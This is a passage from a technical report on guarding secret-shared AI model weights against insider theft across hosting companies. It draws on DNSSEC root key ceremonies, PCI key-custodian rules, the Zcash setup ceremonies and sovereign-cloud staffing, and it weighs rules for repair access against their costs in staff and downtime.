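$$339^7 = 270, \qquad 270^5 = 193.$$

Both entries end up as 193, so the hosts have found a match. An employee on only one list produces a number with no match. A real system uses numbers so large that the other host can't work out the name from them.

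Comparing two lists of 1,000 people takes 4,000 of these calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. Web browsers use related methods to check whether a user's password is on a list of stolen ones. There is no well-known case of rival hosting companies comparing their staff this way, though they would have little reason to announce it.

The method has practical weaknesses. A host could add guessed names to its list to find out who works for a competitor, so someone would have to check the lists before the comparison. The method also finds only people who use the same identity at both hosts. It would miss a North Korean worker using a different stolen identity at each, or two people recruited by the same state. A host may know a temporary technician from an agency only as a name on a day badge, so the agencies would need to supply their lists as well.

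Even with encryption, the hosts would still be using employees' personal data, and EU law requires a valid reason for that. An employee's consent usually counts for little, because it is hard to refuse an employer. EU law also generally stops employers from forbidding a second job outside working hours, although countries may allow restrictions that protect business secrets or prevent conflicts of interest. A technician who has done nothing wrong could therefore lose a job because of a match.

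Hosts could limit the harm by comparing lists of only the 20 or so people at each host who can reach a share, and by telling those people about the check before they accept the role. If the check found a match, one host could move the person to other machines without dismissing them. The lists should also include anyone who has left since the last refresh, because that person may have taken a copy of a current share.

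Comparing suppliers would raise fewer privacy problems. Two hosts could run the same calculation on the names of their contractors and the addresses of their buildings, and disclose only the matches. However, there are few large colocation operators, so a dishonest host could add all their names to its list and see which ones match. An auditor that both hosts trust can compare the lists directly, without cryptography. The auditor then has the complete map, so the owner has to add the auditor's staff to the people it protects from recruitment.

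## Separate custodians, two-person control and key ceremonies

A map of suppliers can show that one technician works at two hosts, but it can't stop that technician from opening a server alone. Payment-card companies, internet administrators and cryptocurrency developers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for years, because they must protect cryptographic keys from the people who look after them.

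### Three controls that are easy to confuse

Separation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people. If one engineer writes a software update and another has to approve it, neither can both plant a hidden change and approve it. Dual control requires two people for a single step. For example, a safe can have two locks, with the keys held by different people. Neither can open the safe alone, but once it is open, both can read what is inside.

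Split knowledge prevents that, because each person knows only one component of the secret. Under the payment-card industry's definition, quoted in *PCI Requirement 3.6.6* (Bartels, 2017), the components "convey no knowledge of the original cryptographic key". Cutting a key in half doesn't meet this standard, according to the industry's rules as reproduced on WithPCI. Someone who holds four digits of an eight-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities left to try, while someone who holds a random share of it still faces all 100 million.

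Secret sharing provides split knowledge between hosts but not dual control within a host, where one administrator may be able to copy the share alone. If every host required two people to copy its share, the minimum number of insiders needed to reconstruct the weights in a 2-of-3 scheme would rise from two to four. It would fall back to two if the same pair worked at two of the hosts.

### How the DNSSEC root key ceremony works

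The best-documented use of all three controls is to protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names like example.org into server addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org. The US company Verisign signs that list with one key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls a more important key, which is used to sign Verisign's.

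ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people from four roles before anyone can use this key. The key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs data without revealing the key. The table combines that statement with the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) from IANA, the part of ICANN that keeps the internet's central registries.

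| Role | What the person controls | Number needed | May serve at both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A second key to every deposit box | 1 | Yes |
| Internal witness | Entry to the safe room, jointly with the administrator | 1 | Yes |
| Controller of the equipment safe | Combination of the safe with the HSM | 1 of 2 | No |
| Controller of the credentials safe | Combination of the safe with the cards | 1 of 2 | No |
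| Crypto officer | Key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 | No |

Preparation starts a month or two earlier. Verisign puts the public keys for the next calendar quarter into a file and sends it to IANA, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

On the day of the ceremony, the administrator and the internal witness escort the others into the safe room. One controller opens the safe that holds the HSM. The other opens a safe of deposit boxes, each of which opens with the administrator's key and one crypto officer's key. Each box contains that officer's smart card in a tamper-evident bag. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room either, so a second administrator and a second witness stay there while the first pair is in the safe room.

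Staff then start a computer that has no hard drive, battery or network connection from an operating system that anyone can download and check. Three officers' cards activate the HSM. The administrator loads Verisign's file from portable media, and the group verifies it either by having a Verisign representative they know read out its hash or by using the software to trace the file back to the previous one. The HSM signs the keys, the administrator exports the result, and staff return everything to the safes.

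Everyone follows a published script, and the internal witness attests that they did. Outside witnesses and an auditor watch, and IANA publishes footage of the room with an annotated copy of the script.

ICANN designed these numbers so that the chance of a colluding group is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. That is roughly right for a site with the minimum staff. The chance that at least one of two people in a role is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are is about 0.38%. With two administrators, two internal witnesses and two controllers for each safe, the chance of a complete dishonest group is

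$$0.0975^4 \times 0.0038 \approx 0.00000034,$$

or about 1 in 3 million. With five administrators and five internal witnesses, it would rise to about 1 in 550,000 and miss the target, because an attacker would have more people to choose from. The calculation also assumes that people turn dishonest independently, which a state that recruits several of them would disprove.

### Who may not serve, and who owns the doors

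Crypto officers can't come from ICANN, its affiliate that runs the key, or Verisign. They are unpaid volunteers, although they can get travel costs and a stipend, and IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* makes them eligible for mandatory retirement after five years. IANA replaces at most one officer per ceremony so that the others can pass on what they know. A trusted person may hold only one role. Nobody with a role in accessing ICANN's key may have a role in accessing Verisign's, and auditors may not have a role in accessing either key.

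When a safe controller leaves, IANA changes the combination. Contractors who haven't passed a background check need a trusted escort at all times. IANA publishes the officers' names and countries, which helps the public trust the process but gives anyone trying to recruit the officers a list of targets.

The two sites are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, near Los Angeles, in buildings run by the colocation operator Equinix. ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report*, an audit for the year to November 2023, explains that Equinix controls the two outermost of the seven security tiers. The audit used the carve-out method, so the auditor didn't test Equinix's controls.

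The shared landlord matters less here than it would for secret-shared weights. Each site has a complete copy of the key, so a thief who can defeat the inner tiers needs only one site. Keeping two shares of the weights in Equinix buildings would be a worse arrangement, because the owner of the weights would be relying on the two sites to stay separate.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony was due, IANA's contractors were replacing old locks in El Segundo when one of the locks failed with the safe still shut. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, which took 20 hours according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that the failure did not endanger the key or interrupt the service.

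The ceremony also needed three crypto officers who could stay in California. One of them wrote APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), which describes how they waited and then held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February. If the officers had flown home, IANA would have had to call everyone back later or change its plans for the next ceremony.

The officers couldn't travel to the next ceremony, in April, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the plan The Register described, they would send their deposit-box keys by courier in sealed bags, ICANN staff would use the keys, and the officers and the auditor would watch on YouTube. The group would produce enough signatures to last nine months instead of three. ICANN staff would then have the deposit-box keys as well as the safes, so most of the separation between organisations would depend on the sealed bags and the video.

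IANA had also considered drilling out the deposit boxes. The crypto officers can't physically stop ICANN from reaching their cards, but they make it very hard to do so in secret. This protection is more useful for a signing key than for model weights, because ICANN can replace a compromised key but nobody can recall stolen weights.

Depending on so many people and devices has also delayed the replacement of the root key. ICANN planned to replace it in 2021 but scheduled the new key's first use for 11 October 2026, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group. Travel restrictions caused the first delays. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that ICANN then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the key would have outlived the manufacturer's support for the HSMs.

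The ceremonies have become routine again. In August 2026 staff destroyed two old HSMs and published a certificate of the destruction, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). The next ceremony took place in Culpeper on 12 November. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides four signing logs and recordings from three cameras. The logs' names suggest that the group prepared signatures for continuing, pausing or reversing the change of key. IANA (2026) also reports that the system has passed 16 consecutive audits without an exception.

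### Payment-card custodians may not share a manager

Banks and payment processors use secret keys to protect the PINs that customers type into cash machines. When people have to handle such a key by hand, each custodian gets one share. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the card industry's security rules, treats a shared manager as a threat in its *PIN Security Requirements*. If three of five shares are enough to form the key, no three custodians may report directly to the same manager. A manager who is also a custodian must not be able to form the key by combining their own share with those of their direct reports. To check compliance, assessors compare the list of custodians with the organisation chart.

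The rule covers only direct managers, so custodians with different managers may still share a director. Companies too small to comply can use training and signed agreements instead, as long as no custodian reports to another. In the invented example, the staffing agency Tallis supplies technicians to all three hosts. If one shift manager at Tallis directs them all, the owner has the problem that this rule addresses, though no host would see it on its own organisation chart.

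Under the PCI Security Standards Council's rules, someone who once held share A in a 2-of-3 scheme may never hold B or C, because the Council assumes that the person may have kept a copy of A. A lifetime ban makes sense for shares that never change, but is unnecessary for hosts that refresh their shares.

Card companies, like ICANN, may keep this equipment in someone else's building. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS PIN Security Requirements FAQs* (2021) allow a cloud service to put its HSMs in a third party's data centre if the service controls all logical access. This arrangement is safer for an HSM, which resists tampering, than for an ordinary server holding a share in memory.

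### Zcash, where one honest participant is enough

The developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the details of payments, had to create public numbers from a secret. Anyone who learned the secret could have forged coins without detection. In October 2016, six people in different places created the numbers together so that none of them would know the whole secret. One of them was Edward Snowden, who took part under a false name and confirmed his role in 2022.

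Each participant raises the previous result to a secret power and then destroys the power. With the small numbers used earlier, the first participant starts from 64 and picks 5, the second picks 7 and the third picks 3. In arithmetic modulo 607,

$$64^5 = 100, \qquad 100^7 = 7, \qquad 7^3 = 343.$$

The final number is 64 raised to the power 5 × 7 × 3. If the first two participants conspire, they know 35 but not the last factor, which they can't work out from the result when the numbers are realistically large. One participant who destroys their secret factor is therefore enough to protect everyone. If each of the six participants had an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all six were dishonest would be 1 in 64 million.

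All six used software from the same team, however, so their honesty couldn't protect against a mistake in it. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that the method from the underlying research paper produced extra values, which were in the ceremony's public transcript. Anyone who understood the flaw could have used them to forge coins. The company fixed the flaw that October and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

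A second set of ceremonies in 2017 and 2018 had far more participants, with 87 in the first stage. Weight hosts can't use the same approach, because Zcash's participants had to destroy their secrets and hosts have to keep theirs. If an owner split a model among 87 hosts, needed every share to rebuild it and kept no other copy, a 1% yearly chance of each host losing its share would mean a 58% yearly chance of losing the model.

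### Sovereign clouds and locally employed staff

European governments worry that US authorities could obtain data from US cloud companies, so several providers now offer "sovereign" clouds with separate staff. These clouds are the largest commercial attempts to keep a company's employees away from machines run by another company, or at least by another part of their own.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It describes the service as physically and logically separate from its other regions. EU residents operate it through German companies, and Amazon plans to move gradually to EU citizens only. But Amazon owns those companies and supplies the software. If a model's owner placed one share in this cloud and another in Amazon's ordinary cloud, different technicians would run the two sites, but Amazon would still host both shares.

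S3NS offers stronger separation. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, whose own staff run a cloud based on Google's technology. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI qualified it under SecNumCloud, a standard that covers ownership as well as security. Non-EU shareholders may each hold at most 24% of a qualified provider, and together at most 39%, so a wholly owned Amazon subsidiary couldn't qualify.

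S3NS still depends on Google for updates, which it says it inspects before installing. If the owner chose S3NS and Google as two hosts, a malicious change at Google might reach both shares unless S3NS caught it. The qualification is good evidence of who owns and runs the service, but it can't guarantee that inspectors will find a well-hidden backdoor in a huge codebase.

Microsoft promised in 2025 that only staff living in Europe would control remote access to its European cloud. Engineers elsewhere can still work on it while European staff approve and watch. This resembles the digital escorts, and it would fail in the same way if the European staff didn't understand the commands. The arrangement also doesn't remove the parent company's legal duties. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never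 go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

None of these services is designed to stop one technician from working at two clouds. Requiring staff to live locally may make this more likely, because competing clouds in one region then hire from a smaller pool.

### Which parts of weight hosting suit a ceremony

ICANN's key takes up a few hundred bytes and stays in a safe for most of the year. A share of a trillion-weight model fills about 8 terabytes, which might be spread over 20 servers that run all day. Such servers fail often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, 20 servers with eight GPUs each would have about 28 interruptions a year. Most would need only a restart, but seven people can't gather every time.

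Ceremonies could still protect the key that encrypts a share on disk. At each host, staff could load a master key into an HSM in front of witnesses, and the HSM could then automatically release working keys to servers that pass a check. That check would be the weak point, since someone who fooled it with an attack like TEE.fail could get a working key without attending any ceremony.

The splitting step is a better fit for a key ceremony because it happens only when the owner has a new model to distribute. A computer with no network connection or internal drive could read the weights from one disk and write each share to its own set of disks, encrypted for the host that will receive it. At 5 gigabytes a second for each share, this would take about 27 minutes. A representative of each host could check the software, count the disks in and out, and take away that host's share. These witnesses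 couldn't know whether the owner had other copies elsewhere, but they would make it harder for the person running the program to keep a copy.

Software releases need a lighter procedure, because a security fix can't wait for the next quarterly meeting. If every host has to sign each update, as suggested earlier, each host could give signing devices to two engineers so that one is usually available. The engineers should read the source code, then build the program from it and compare hashes, which would catch a program that doesn't match its source. Even both steps together might not catch a design error like the Zcash flaw.

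### Rules for people who repair the servers

Most physical access comes from ordinary repairs, which need their own rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear no technician, contractor or AI agent for two hosts | One insider reaching two shares | Separate teams |
| Don't let one manager or agency coordinator direct staff who can reach *k* shares | Pressure from a shared boss | More agencies or managers |
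| Have the host's own engineer watch all hardware work | An outsider acting alone | Staff on call |
| Remove the share before anyone opens a server | Theft during the repair | Spare servers |
| Inspect the server before reloading the share | A hidden device that reads it later | Slower repairs |
| Refresh the shares between one firm's visits to different hosts | Matching copies from two visits | Less flexible scheduling |

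The first rule is strict if it covers whole companies, because warranties can force hosts with the same brand of server to use the same repair firm. In that case, the owner could accept one firm with a separate team for each host, provided the teams had different managers and accounts.

The engineer who watches a repair should work for the host where it takes place. If the owner sent its own inspector to watch repairs at all three hosts, that inspector would gain access to every share.

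Removing and reloading the share takes little time. If 20 servers hold 8 terabytes, each has about 400 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can reload in five and a half minutes. Inspection takes longer, but a host could avoid the wait by putting a checked spare into service and repairing the faulty machine elsewhere. For larger jobs, such as installing new firmware on every server, the hosts should also take turns, for the same reason that airlines service engines on separate visits.

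These rules do little against a remote administrator, who never touches the hardware. For remote access, the host should require a second person to approve any command that could read memory.

### What the rules cost

Suppose a manufacturer has eight engineers in a city and divides them into teams of three, three and two. If each engineer is away 20% of the time, independently of the others, the smallest team will have nobody available about 4% of the time, or 15 days a year. The manufacturer can hire more people, but there may not be enough work to keep them busy or to maintain their skills.

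Slower repairs can also keep the service offline for longer. Suppose each host in a 3-of-3 scheme has no spare servers and has four faults a year that take it offline. If each repair takes four hours, the service is down for up to 48 hours a year. If finding an escort and inspecting the machine stretches each repair to 24 hours, the service is down for up to 12 days a year. A 2-of-3 scheme would avoid most of this downtime.

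Two-person rules can become a formality because the second person almost never sees anything suspicious. The NSA's unlocked racks are one example. Hosts are likely to have the same problem when an engineer has watched a hundred legitimate disk replacements and has other work waiting. The pressure to skip the inspection will be greatest during an outage, when skipping it may make the repair faster.

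An owner can check for this with drills. A technician taking part in the drill tries something forbidden, such as plugging in an unapproved device, and the host records whether the watcher steps in. Even if watchers stop all of the first 20 attempts, the owner can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than 14% of attempts like those. The drills would have to vary, because a watcher who learns to look for unapproved devices may still miss a malicious command.
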